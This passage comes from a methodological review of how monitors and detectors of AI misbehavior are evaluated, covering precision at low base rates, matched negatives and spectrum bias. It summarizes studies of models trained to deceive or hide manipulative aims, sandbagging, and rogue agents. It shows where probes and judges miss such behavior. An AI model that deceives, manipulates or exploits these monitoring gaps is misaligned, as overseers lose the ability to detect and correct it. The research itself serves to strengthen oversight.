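AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either collection, did transfer. On AgentDojo it had an AUROC of 0.93 with either language model. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude. The Claude figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 20% to 59%) because it depends on about 15 false alarms among 392 harmless sessions. Some of those false alarms occurred because Claude refused to answer, which the monitor counts as a flag. Meta had also evaluated the monitor on AgentDojo, so both precision figures may be optimistic. On AgentDrift, precision is lower with Claude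 than with Llama, at only 5.4%. Precision measured with one model on one benchmark may therefore not hold for a different model or benchmark.

### Judges of manipulation and deception

Language-model judges have similar trouble with manipulative answers. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, studied what they call hidden intentions, such as an undisclosed wish to sell a product or make the user feel guilty. They set up two small language models to manipulate users on certain topics and answer normally otherwise. One version promoted Mercedes whenever someone asked about cars. The test set covers ten kinds of manipulation with about 400 exchanges each, half of them manipulative.

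The judges' prompt either described the kind of manipulation to look for or asked only whether the answer was manipulative in some way. The second condition is closer to the position of an auditor who doesn't know what a model may be hiding. The study plots precision at low base rates but doesn't list the values, which can be calculated from its error rates. The table uses averages over the ten kinds of manipulation.

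| Judge | Told what to look for | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 50% | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 88% | 9.9% | 90% | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 80% | 18.9% | 81% | 32% | 4% |
| o3 | Yes | 78% | 10.1% | 89% | 46% | 7% |
| o3 | No | 48% | 3.5% | 93% | 61% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 93% | 15.4% | 86% | 40% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 98% | 65.8% | 60% | 14% | 1% |

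GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, also reaches only 7% precision at a base rate of 1% when its prompt doesn't describe what to look for. Describing all ten kinds of misbehavior in one prompt doesn't help either. With that prompt, GPT-4.1 flagged 29% of harmless answers, more than with no description, and its precision at a 1% base rate would be 3%.

On the balanced test set, o3's F1 was 81% when it had a description of the kind of manipulation and 57% when it didn't, and Srivastav and colleagues treat the drop as a loss of performance. At a base rate of 1%, however, F1 calculated from the average error rates is higher without the description (20% against 13%), because o3 raised only a third as many false alarms without it. o3 also missed more than half of the manipulative answers when it had no description, including every case of deliberate vagueness, so an auditor who wanted to know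 whether a model was manipulative at all might still prefer to provide one.

Accuracy varies widely between kinds of misbehavior, which the averages don't show. When given a description, GPT-4.1 recognized needless refusals with 99% recall and 82% precision on the balanced set, but its precision would be 18% at a base rate of 5%. It made no mistakes on invented consensus, such as "most people think", but the test had only 200 negatives of that kind. Its false-positive rate could therefore be as high as 1.5%, and its precision at a 1% base rate could be as low as 40%.

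Some of the false alarms may be correct detections, because an answer labeled harmless for lacking one kind of manipulation could contain another, and a judge that flagged it would be marked wrong. Srivastav and colleagues still regard their test as a best case, since the manipulation was obvious and confined to a single answer. That is a good reason to expect lower recall in practice, but false alarms could be more or less common, depending on how ordinary answers compare with the harmless ones in the test.

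Results for deception probes are harder to convert to precision at low base rates. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements by agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of deceptive sessions at a 2% false-positive rate, and 18.9% at a 1% rate. Precision can't be calculated from these figures because the false-positive rate counts single turns while recall counts whole sessions. The stricter threshold halved the false-positive rate but cut recall by two thirds, so the ratio of recall to false alarms got worse.

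### Tests with no false alarms

The best case for high precision comes from Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse on platforms with young users. The messages it screens need not come from an AI, but it faces the same statistical problem as detectors of AI misbehavior. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested it on 1,179 harmful and 1,153 harmless messages and conversations, all written by language models in English, Ukrainian or mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. Most of the harmless cases, such as a genuine bank warning or a scam message with the request for money removed, resemble harmful ones.

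The system raised no false alarms on the English cases in three of the six categories. Computed precision there would be 100%, which is not very informative, so Tuzhykov reports a conservative figure based on the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for recall and the upper end of the interval for the false-positive rate.

| Category | Recall | False-positive rate | Conservative precision at 1% | At 5% | At 10% |
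|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 84.9% | 0% | 19.5% | 55.7% | 72.7% |
| Recruitment of money mules | 94.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 61.8% |
| Social engineering | 92.5% | 4.3% | 8.3% | 32.1% | 49.9% |
| Romance scams | 85.5% | 0% | 20.0% | 56.5% | 73.3% |
| Gambling harm | 85.6% | 0% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 73.4% |
| Bullying | 89.1% | 1.7% | 11.9% | 41.4% | 59.9% |

The conservative figures are low mainly because each category has fewer than 120 harmless English cases, so a detector that raised no false alarms in testing could still have a false-positive rate of 3.2%. To show that the payment-fraud detector has a precision of at least 90% at a base rate of 1%, a tester would need roughly 3,100 harmless cases with no false alarms. The true precision could be much higher than the table's figures, particularly on ordinary traffic, where fewer harmless messages look like fraud. In the three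 categories where detectors raised false alarms, the observed rates give a precision of 18% to 36% at a 1% base rate.

Results also varied with the model that wrote the test cases. Recall was 94% on cases written by Claude and 90% on those by Gemini, but 68% on a small set by Qwen, which had written none of the main test set. The false-positive rate was 7.7% on the Qwen cases, against 0.7% on Claude's. Only 54 cases came from Qwen, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the gap suggests that the headline results may be too favorable. The vendor, which had engaged the company that paid for the study, gave the author free access to the system but had no editorial control.

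A detector with high precision can still miss many cases. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict from the opening steps of an agent's plan that it will end in something unethical. At a base rate of 8%, GPT-5.4 has a precision of 100% but misses 31% of the unethical plans, while Gemma 3 27B misses only 14% but has a precision of 35%. On the original benchmark, Gemma had the higher F1, at 83.9% against 81.5%. At a base rate of 8%, their recall and precision imply an F1 of 50% for Gemma and 82% for GPT-5.4. Formulas predict this kind of reversal when one detector flags plans much more readily than the other.

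GPT-5.4's result is a counterexample at a base rate of 8%, but it is much weaker evidence about rarer behavior. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 1,000 ethical plans, its precision could still be as low as 19% at a base rate of 0.1%.

### Where the assumed base rates come from

*PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that its 8% is an estimate of how often users make malicious requests, not how often models misbehave, and uses it as the closest available proxy. *StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors for agents that go rogue, uses a similar rate, 8.1%, which is the share of rogue runs in its own test set. At that rate, its language-model judge, with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate, has a precision of 60%. A monitor based on fixed patterns has a precision of 8.9%, hardly more than the 8.1% expected from flagging runs at random.

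The paper calls this base rate realistic and treats the judge's 60% precision as a sign that the judge would be useful in practice. At a base rate of 1%, the same judge's precision would be 15%, and at 0.1% it would be 1.7%. If rogue runs were as rare as the dishonesty that Anthropic estimated at one in 500,000 completions, about one flag in 29,000 would be correct. The comparison between the two monitors still holds at these lower base rates, but the judge's flags would be too imprecise to rely on.

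*HALLMARK* (2026) makes this distinction explicitly for tools that detect made-up references in scientific papers. At a base rate of 2%, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 flags would be false. Even the best tool raises four or five false alarms for each true catch at base rates of 1% to 2%. The paper argues that the tools rank the same at every base rate, which is true for precision but not for F1, as GPT-5.4 and Gemma illustrate.

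Here too, the assumed base rate may be too high. *HALLMARK* cites a count of 53 affected papers among 4,841 at a large machine-learning conference, or 1.1%. But the tools' precision depends on the share of references that are made up, which must be below 1.1% if most references in those papers are genuine. Their precision would then be lower as well.

### What the studies recommend

Abbasi and colleagues turn their results into seven recommendations for anyone who evaluates detectors of hijacked agents:

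1. Report AUROC together with calibrated average precision and the precision at a fixed threshold, for stated base rates such as 1% to 10%.
2. Describe the mix of negatives behind every precision figure, and give the false-positive rate for each kind of negative and the recall for each kind of attack.
3. Report how many of the tool calls in the test involve tools that the detector saw in training, and include a test with many new ones.
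4. Set thresholds without using the test data, and report how they perform on each test set. If new tools may appear, hide tool names at random during training.
5. Test a simple text classifier to find out whether wording alone separates the classes, and vary any cues that an attacker controls.
6. When testing a detector on a second benchmark, also train the same type of detector on that benchmark, and explain how unsuccessful attacks are labeled.
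7. Evaluate released monitors in the same way, including their built-in decision rules at a stated base rate.

The first two need no new data if the developers have kept the scores and know what kind of case each negative is. *PIDS-Bench* illustrates why they belong together. At one attack in 100 inputs, its fine-tuned detector would have 43% precision if harmless inputs were like those in the main test set, of which it flags about 1%. But it flags 31% of harmless prompts about security and related topics from public collections. If all harmless traffic looked like those prompts, its precision would be about 3%.

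Since developers seldom know the base rate, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of base rates, and separately for situations in which attacks are more or less common. It also suggests checking only at important moments, such as before a large bank transfer. A detector that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 0.1% of harmless interactions would have a precision of 47% if one interaction in 1,000 were an attack. If one in 100 large transfers were an attack, checking only those transfers would raise precision to 90%, but attacks that don't involve a large transfer would go unchecked.

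## How the choice of harmless cases changes the false-positive rate

The calculations so far varied the base rate and kept each detector's false-positive rate at its measured value. But that value is an average over the harmless cases in the test. A weapons detector may almost never flag a recipe or a travel plan, yet flag one in ten questions from chemistry students. Its overall false-positive rate then depends on the proportion of each in the test, so developers largely determine the rate they measure when they choose the harmless cases.

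### An average over kinds of traffic

Suppose the negatives fall into groups, such as ordinary conversations and harmless questions close to the forbidden topic. If *q*(*g*) is the share of negatives that belong to group *g*, and FPR(*g*) is the share of that group that the detector flags, then:

FPR = Σ *q*(*g*) × FPR(*g*)

Take a detector that flags 0.1% of ordinary traffic and 10% of near-topic traffic. It has 90% recall, and the base rate is 0.1%.

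| Negatives | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 0.1% | 47% |
| 98% ordinary, 2% near-topic | 0.3% | 23% |
| Half ordinary, half near-topic | 5.05% | 1.8% |
| All near-topic | 10% | 0.9% |

If the second row describes real use, a test on ordinary traffic alone doubles the apparent precision, and a test on near-topic traffic alone understates it by a factor of 26. Near-topic questions are only 2% of the negatives in that row, but they cause two thirds of the false alarms. Precision would therefore be 31% if they made up 1% of negatives and 13% if they made up 5%. Abbasi and colleagues found a smaller, threefold difference in precision between ordinary and hard negatives, because their detector flagged hard negatives only about three times as often as ordinary ones.

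Any developer who adds extra hard negatives to a test set therefore breaks the assumption of a pure base-rate shift.

### Measured rates on different traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the predecessor of the Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues later improved. Sharma's team trained one version to block only information about chemical weapons and ran it on several kinds of traffic. The last column of the table gives the precision that each false-positive rate would produce at 90% recall and a base rate of 0.1%.

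| Traffic | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% | 19% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam | 1.50% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% | 2.6% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% | 0.3% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The figures for Claude.ai and WildChat count the refusals that the classifiers added to the model's own, and the Claude.ai sample may include a few true positives. Real base rates would also differ between rows, since requests for chemical weapons are presumably more common in chemistry conversations than in general ones.

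Under the weighted formula, the overall rate would exceed 0.38% if questions like those in GPQA made up more than 1.5% of Claude.ai conversations, even if the classifiers flagged nothing else. The average could therefore look acceptable to the company while the classifiers blocked a quarter of a research chemist's questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the harmless chemistry questions at the same level of robustness to attacks. They concluded that the rate on GPQA is high mainly because the classifiers lack ability, which larger ones could overcome.

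Ordinary traffic also varies by source. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. At 90% recall and a base rate of 0.1%, precision is 47% with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 70% with a rate of 0.038%, so WildChat understated how precise the detectors would be on Anthropic's traffic. Detectors with equal rates on WildChat also differed on other harmless requests. An activation probe and a separate language-model classifier both flagged 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

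The Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues gives the most detailed breakdown, with four false-positive rates for each detector of cyberattack requests. The detectors include the probe the researchers selected for further experiments, a probe designed by an automated search called AlphaEvolve, and two Gemini models acting as judges.

| Detector | Short coding prompts | Very long coding prompts | Security questions | Multi-turn security conversations |
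|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 11.48% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 1.72% | 5.37% | 6.56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.09% | 19.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.71% | 13.11% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 6.04% | 9.84% |

The last two columns contain hard negatives, which every detector in the table flagged at least five times as often as short coding prompts. The very long prompts show that length can matter as much as topic. The researchers made them by adding whole code repositories to coding requests from the same test set as the short prompts, which brought the average length above 900,000 tokens. The MultiMax probe flagged 1.12% of the short prompts but about 80% of the long ones. This probe adds up the highest token score from each of its 20 heads, which are separate scoring units. With so many tokens, some probably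 score high even when nothing in the prompt is harmful. A developer who tested only short prompts would have seen a false-positive rate not far from the selected probe's 0.7%.

The mix of traffic can also change which detector raises fewer false alarms. If all traffic consisted of short coding prompts and security questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash would raise fewer false alarms than the selected probe when security questions made up less than about 5% of negatives, and more when they made up a larger share.

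Two details of the Gemini study limit how far these numbers generalize. The researchers chose the probes' thresholds on data without hard negatives, so that step did not limit the rates in the last two columns. All the published rates for multi-turn conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that this set had only 61 conversations. If so, the selected probe's 11.48% represents seven false alarms, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 22%.

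### How matching can bias a test in either direction

Easy negatives lower a detector's measured false-positive rate because the topic alone distinguishes them from the positives. If all the positives are requests for chemical weapons and all the negatives are small talk, a detector that flags any mention of chemistry will look perfect. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* describes a medical equivalent called anti-matching, in which researchers deliberately pair each patient with a healthy person who differs in a known risk factor, such as age. A blood test then seems to produce fewer false positives than it would in a normal population.

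Matched hard negatives have the opposite effect and make the false-positive rate look higher than it is in use. They are still the right cases for testing whether a detector can tell dangerous chemistry from harmless chemistry, and they are valuable in training. Sharma and colleagues generated training negatives from a list of permitted topics, including harmless chemistry. This improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40% compared with training on a general pool of harmless text alone. However, they left out one batch of supposedly harmless examples from automated red-teaming because these resembled the forbidden categories so closely that they added noise to the training data.

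The features researchers match on also matter. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* warns against matching on anything that lies on the path between cause and disease, because this hides differences that a good marker should detect. Suppose researchers paired every hijacked agent session with a harmless session containing the same sequence of tool calls. A monitor that looks only at tool calls could do no better than chance, even if those sequences almost never occur in harmless use.

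Matching by topic can also make the measured false-positive rate too low if the two halves of each pair come from different sources. If red-teamers type the positives by hand and a language model writes the matched negatives, only the positives will contain typing errors, so a detector that reacts to typing errors will raise few false alarms in the test. Real chemistry students also make typing errors, and the detector would flag many of their questions. AgentDrift is a documented case of this problem, because its templates let a text classifier separate hijacked from harmless sessions by their wording. Knowing how much real traffic concerns chemistry would not correct the result, because the measured FPR(*g*) for chemistry questions is itself wrong.

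The best protection is to produce the harmful and harmless cases in the same way. Kramár and colleagues did this for their long prompts, adding code repositories to attacks and harmless requests by a similar procedure, so that a detector can't tell them apart by length or the presence of code. But their jailbreaks and retold attacks have no harmless counterparts in the same disguises. A detector that reacted to the disguise itself would have a higher measured recall and barely any change in its measured false-positive rate.

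### What epidemiologists found about matching

Medical researchers have faced this problem for longer. They measure how well a biomarker score, such as the level of a protein in the blood, separates people with a disease from people without it. Because age affects many biomarkers, they often match the two groups by choosing healthy participants of the same ages as the patients. Studies of bankruptcy that pair failed firms with similar surviving ones use the same design. Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, noted that statisticians had studied matching thoroughly for research into the causes of disease but not for measuring accuracy. They found that ignoring the matching variable, such as age, in the analysis can bias the measured accuracy.

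*Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) shows how age can distort the measured accuracy of the blood test for prostate cancer. Older men have higher levels of the protein the test measures and are also more likely to have cancer. A ROC curve that pools all ages therefore credits the test with accuracy that comes from age alone. A single threshold also gives healthy older men far more false positives than healthy younger men. Choosing healthy men whose ages match those of the men with cancer removes the first effect, but a pooled curve from the matched sample still applies the same threshold to all ages, so it understates how well the test works among men of the same age.

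The same thing can happen with AI detectors if topic takes the place of age. Suppose 90% of positives are about computer security, but only 10% of real negatives are. In a topic-matched test, 90% of the negatives are about security too. Consider two imaginary detectors:

- The content detector judges whether a request is harmful but gives higher scores to anything about security. It scores harmless and harmful security requests 0.4 and 0.6, and other harmless and harmful requests 0.1 and 0.3.
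- The topic detector gives every security request 0.5 and everything else 0.1.

| AUROC | Within one topic | Topic-matched test | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content detector | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Topic detector | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The content detector ranks a pair of requests incorrectly only when the harmful one is on another topic (score 0.3) and the harmless one is about security (score 0.4). Such pairs make up 9% of all pairs in the matched test but 1% in real traffic. The topic detector can't distinguish harmful from harmless requests within a topic, yet it would do well in real traffic because most harmful requests are about security and most harmless ones aren't.

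Janes and Pepe recommend a covariate-adjusted ROC curve. Translated to this example, the analyst sets a separate threshold for each topic, so that the detector flags the same share *t* of harmless cases in each. The adjusted recall at *t* is then the average of the recalls within topics, weighted by each topic's share of the positives:

adjusted recall(*t*) = Σ *p*(*g*) × recall in *g* at a false-positive rate of *t*

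Here *p*(*g*) is the share of positives that belong to topic *g*. An equivalent method replaces each score with its percentile among harmless cases on the same topic and then draws an ordinary ROC curve. The area under the adjusted curve is 1.00 for the content detector and 0.50 for the topic detector. Matching does not distort this result if the negatives within each topic are a random sample of the real negatives on that topic. Janes and Pepe showed in 2008 that a matched sample is often the most efficient design for estimating the adjusted curve.

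You can't tell from a matched sample alone how accurate a detector would be across all traffic, or how much it would add to a simpler method. A company might want to know whether the content detector is worth its cost when a cheap topic filter is already running. Together, they separate the classes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. The filter alone has an AUROC of 0.50 in the matched test, so the detector seems to add 0.50, but in real traffic the filter alone reaches 0.90 and the detector adds only 0.10.

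Errors of this size occur in medical examples. *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases* (Pepe, Fan and colleagues, 2012) compared matched and unmatched designs in simulated data and in data from a study to identify critically ill patients. Matching understated the biomarker's performance on its own and exaggerated, by a factor of two to ten, how much it added to the known risk factors. In some examples it also reversed the ranking of two biomarkers. The biases were worst when the biomarker was strongly correlated with the matching variables. This suggests that the biases for AI detectors would be largest when scores depend heavily on topic.

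### Reweighting a matched test to real traffic

Pepe and colleagues could correct these biases with information about how common the matching factors were in the population. Huang (2016), in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, works out one such correction for AUROC. Each case gets a weight equal to one divided by its probability of entering the sample, and each pair of a positive and a negative counts by the product of its two weights:

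weighted AUROC = (total weight of pairs in which the positive scores higher) / (total weight of all pairs)

For negatives, these weights are proportional to a group's share of real traffic divided by its share of the test. In the topic-matched test above, each harmless security request gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11, and each other harmless request gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. With these weights, the content detector's AUROC rises from 0.91 to its true value of 0.99, and the topic detector's rises from 0.50 to 0.90. Applying the same weights to the false-positive rate gives the formula at the start of this section.

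*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* (Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of weighting on a group in which the model's accuracy was known. The group was 4,377 Dutch women, 163 of whom developed breast cancer within ten years. In the full group, a model that predicts breast cancer had a C-index of 0.65 (a version of AUROC for events that happen over time). The researchers then repeatedly drew samples of 163 women with cancer and 163 without. Even without matching, the average C-index in these samples was only 0.61, because women followed for longer were more likely to be sampled. Matching on non-genetic risk increased the bias, and weighting removed it in every design.

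The matched samples understated the gain from adding genetic data, the opposite of the error Pepe and colleagues found. Adding the data raised the C-index by 10 points in the full group, 7 in the unmatched samples and 4 in the samples matched on risk. Matching can't explain the whole shortfall, since the unmatched samples also understated the gain. But readers still can't assume that a matched test always exaggerates what a detector adds.

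Weighting can only work for groups that the test includes. If every negative is near-topic, the test contains no information about the other 98% of harmless traffic. A small number of ordinary negatives helps only a little. Suppose a test contains 500 ordinary and 500 near-topic negatives, and the detector flags none of the ordinary ones and 50 of the near-topic ones. The false-positive rate on ordinary traffic could still be as high as 0.6%. With 2% near-topic traffic, 90% recall and a base rate of 0.1%, precision could then be anywhere from 10% to 31%, even if the 10% false-positive rate measured on near-topic negatives is exactly right.

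The developer also needs to know the real shares. Estimating them is easier than estimating the base rate of misbehavior, because near-topic traffic is more common and sorting conversations by topic requires no judgment about harm. A language model can do the sorting, but its errors matter when the topic is rare. If 2% of conversations are near-topic and the model finds all of them but wrongly includes 1% of the rest, the estimated share will be almost 3%, and the estimated precision will fall from 23% to about 19%. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to find the WildChat chemistry conversations and kept only those it labeled with at least 99% confidence. This threshold is sensible for collecting clear examples to measure FPR(*g*), but a count based on it could miss many chemistry conversations and underestimate *q*(*g*).

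A detector trained on matched data may need a correction to its scores as well, because matching removes the association between topic and harm that exists in real use. *Epigenome-wide discovery and evaluation of leukocyte DNA methylation markers*, a study of blood markers for colorectal cancer, had matched patients and healthy people on age and sex. To estimate how its models would perform in the whole screening population, it corrected their log odds as follows:

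corrected log odds = log odds from the matched model − log odds from age and sex in the matched sample + log odds from age and sex in the population

The study then weighted its participants to match the population's ages and sexes. A similar correction can be made for topic. Suppose a detector trained on balanced, topic-matched pairs gives a request a 90% probability of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. Its training data had equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests on every topic. If the real odds of harm are 1 to 100 for security requests and 1 to 10,000 for others, multiplying 9 by the real odds and converting the result to a probability gives about 8% for a security request and 0.09% for any other.

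All these corrections rely on the harmless test cases in each group resembling the harmless cases in real traffic. "Chemistry" is too broad a group for the classifier of Sharma and colleagues, because its false-positive rate was 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on another. Separate rates for narrower groups also let other companies estimate their own false-positive rate by weighting each group by its share of their harmless traffic. If 30% of the harmless traffic at a chemistry publisher resembled GPQA questions and the rest resembled Claude.ai conversations, the classifier would flag about 8% of it, 21 times the rate on Claude.ai.

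## Why recall on red-team examples may not hold in use

Recall is also an average, taken over kinds of misbehavior. A detector may catch almost every user who states a harmful purpose openly and miss most of those who hide it. If *p*(*k*) is the share of positives that belong to kind *k*, and recall(*k*) is the share of that kind that the detector flags, then:

recall = Σ *p*(*k*) × recall(*k*)

Suppose a detector catches 98% of overt cases and 40% of subtle ones. Its red-team test set contains mostly overt cases, but most cases in real use are subtle. The table assumes a false-positive rate of 1% and a base rate of 0.1%.

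| | Test mix | Mix in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Overt cases | 90% | 20% |
| Subtle cases | 10% | 80% |
| Recall | 92% | 52% |
| Precision | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| Positives missed per million cases | 78 | 484 |

Precision falls by less than half, but the detector misses six times as many positives. Changing the base rate in the precision formula doesn't correct for the drop in recall, because recall is a separate input to the formula. The company might not notice the drop from its flags either, because at low base rates precision depends almost entirely on the product of recall and the base rate. If reviewers find that 4.9% of flags are correct, recall could be 52% at a base rate of 0.1%, or 92% at a base rate of 0.056%.

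Reweighting by kind would correct recall, as it does the false-positive rate, if the developer knew the real mix of positives. But positives are too rare for the developer to learn that mix by sampling traffic, and the developer can't classify cases it hasn't found. Without the real mix, the test in this example shows only that recall is between 40% and 98%. Recall could fall outside even that range if real cases include a kind that the red-teamers never tried.

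### Severe cases in medical studies

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in 1978 that a diagnostic test can look better than it is when a study covers too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. They discussed two tests that had disappointed doctors after raising high hopes, including one for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some cancers release. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) explains that recall comes out too high when the patients are the "sickest of the sick", and that easy negatives make the false-positive rate come out too low.

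Lijmer and colleagues (1999) estimated the size of the effect by comparing 218 evaluations of medical tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a test flags a positive divided by the odds that it flags a negative. In the running example, this ratio is 9 divided by 1/99, or 891. Studies that recruited patients and a separate control group had odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those in studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

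If the running example's ratio of 891 were three times too high, the true ratio would be 297. That could mean a recall of 75% with the same false-positive rate, or a false-positive rate of 2.9% with the same recall. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision would be 7% with the lower recall and 3% with the higher false-positive rate, so a developer can't predict precision from the ratio alone. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* also points out that the ratio may hardly change when a bias raises recall and the false-positive rate together, so the ratio can conceal such a bias completely.

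Later evidence is mixed. A larger analysis of 487 studies found that comparing severe cases with healthy controls multiplied the odds ratio by 4.9, but only five of them used that design, and the interval runs from 0.6 to 37. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* left out four studies whose controls had never been suspected of having the disease, and the results barely changed. However, only five studies remained, and the interval for recall was 59% to 92%, so a considerable bias could have gone undetected.

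*Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, which covers AI systems that look for dying bone in hip scans, even reports the opposite effect. The odds ratio was 111 in studies with healthy controls and 423 in studies whose controls had other diseases. Recall was also higher when controls had other diseases, at 95% against 89%. Since recall is calculated only from patients with osteonecrosis, the two groups of studies probably differed in more than their controls. The medical evidence gives developers of AI detectors a reason to expect inflated recall, but it doesn't tell them how much to correct for.

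### Misbehavior produced on request

In AI, the nearest equivalent to a severe case is misbehavior that researchers produce on purpose, such as by instructing or training a model to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that such deception resembles the kind that worries them most, in which a model deliberately creates a false belief to bring about some outcome. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may simply be reacting to the name automatically, and a model told to play a deceptive character may have no intention of misleading anyone.

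An instruction to lie may also leave its own trace in a model's activations, and a probe can learn to detect that trace instead of the lie. For example, the baseline probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* was trained on prompts that ask the model to pretend to be honest or deceptive. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.374, worse than chance, on questions where the model, under pressure, misstated facts it knew.

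The researchers then trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and ways of combining tokens. The choice of prompts explained 71% of the variation in performance, and layer only 3%. Prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC on the pressured answers to 0.697, but the researchers found these prompts by looking at the results on that dataset. When they had to choose one pair of prompts in advance for all ten datasets, the average AUROC rose only from 0.689 to 0.721.

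*Beyond Liars' Bench* shows how such differences affect recall. It trained a probe on direct factual lies and tested it on four other kinds of lie, using activations from about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. The probe flagged any answer it rated at least 50% likely to be a lie.

| Kind of lie | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself, as instructed | 0.84 | 99% |
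| Denying that it knows the user's gender, after training to keep it secret | 0.56 | 10% |
| Choosing wrong answers to technical questions in a harmful context | 0.31 | 76% |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0% |

This probe's overall recall could be anything from 0% to 99%, depending on the mix of lies. Where recall was 76%, the AUROC of 0.31 implies that the probe also flagged more than half of the honest answers, so the high recall does not show that it worked. An AUROC below 0.5 means that lies tend to get lower scores than honest answers. Reversing the scores would improve the results in the bottom two rows but ruin the result in the top one, and a developer who had never seen these kinds of lie would not know when to reverse them.

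More training data doesn't reliably help. *Beyond Liars' Bench* also trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions and a mixture of all three, and the mixture was not the best choice for any dataset. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, probes with full access to a model's layers had an average AUROC of 0.99 on instructed lies, the kind they were trained on, and 0.67 on other kinds. Once the training set grew beyond about 560 transcripts, the AUROC on instructed lies kept rising while the average on the other kinds declined, so a developer who tested only on instructed lies would miss the decline.

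These failures don't show that the activations lack the necessary information. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.71 and 0.87 on two sets about concealing insider trading and 0.61 on one about deliberate underperformance in tests. Probes trained on the target datasets reached 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87. (Even these tests were probably easier than real use, since the researchers dropped every answer that a language model had labeled ambiguous.)

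Yoo and Skapars then split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions in which the training examples varied most. They used labeled examples from each target dataset to search for the components that transferred best. A probe using eight to 15 of these did nearly as well as one trained on the target, although its weights still came from role-play alone. They also tried choosing components without target data, by asking a language model which ones seemed to represent a general contrast between honesty and deception. This raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 on one of the insider-trading sets, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on underperformance.

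A handful of real positives is unlikely to solve the problem. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that when a probe was trained on only one to ten positives, adding many negatives raised its recall on e-mail spam by nine percentage points compared with a balanced training set, but lowered its recall by three points on spam text messages, which it had not seen in training. (Both figures are averages over five probes at a 1% false-positive rate.) A few examples may therefore be enough to find more cases of the same kind, but the experiment gives little reason to expect good recall on a different kind. Language-model judges have a similar weakness. Without a description of what to look for, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative answers.

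All of these studies compare one artificial kind of deception with another. To measure a detector's recall on strategic deception, researchers would need cases that they could confidently label as strategic. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have no such cases, but don't predict that detectors will fail on strategic deception. Recall could even be higher than in the test, because a detector that recognizes deliberate plans perfectly might miss test examples in which the deception is a trained reflex. Overt test examples make it more likely that the test overstates recall, but nobody has measured this error for strategic deception.

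### Cases that an earlier detector found

Companies can avoid artificial examples by collecting misbehavior from real use, but they usually find it with a detector. In the opening example, the detector catches 196 of every 200 overt cases and 320 of every 800 subtle ones. If the company makes a test set from these 516 cases, the same detector will have a recall of 100% on it. A new detector that catches 98% of overt cases and 40% of subtle ones, with misses unrelated to those of the old detector, will have a recall of 62% on the test set but 52% in real use. Its recall is higher on the test set because overt cases make up 38% of the test set but 20% of the misbehavior in real use.

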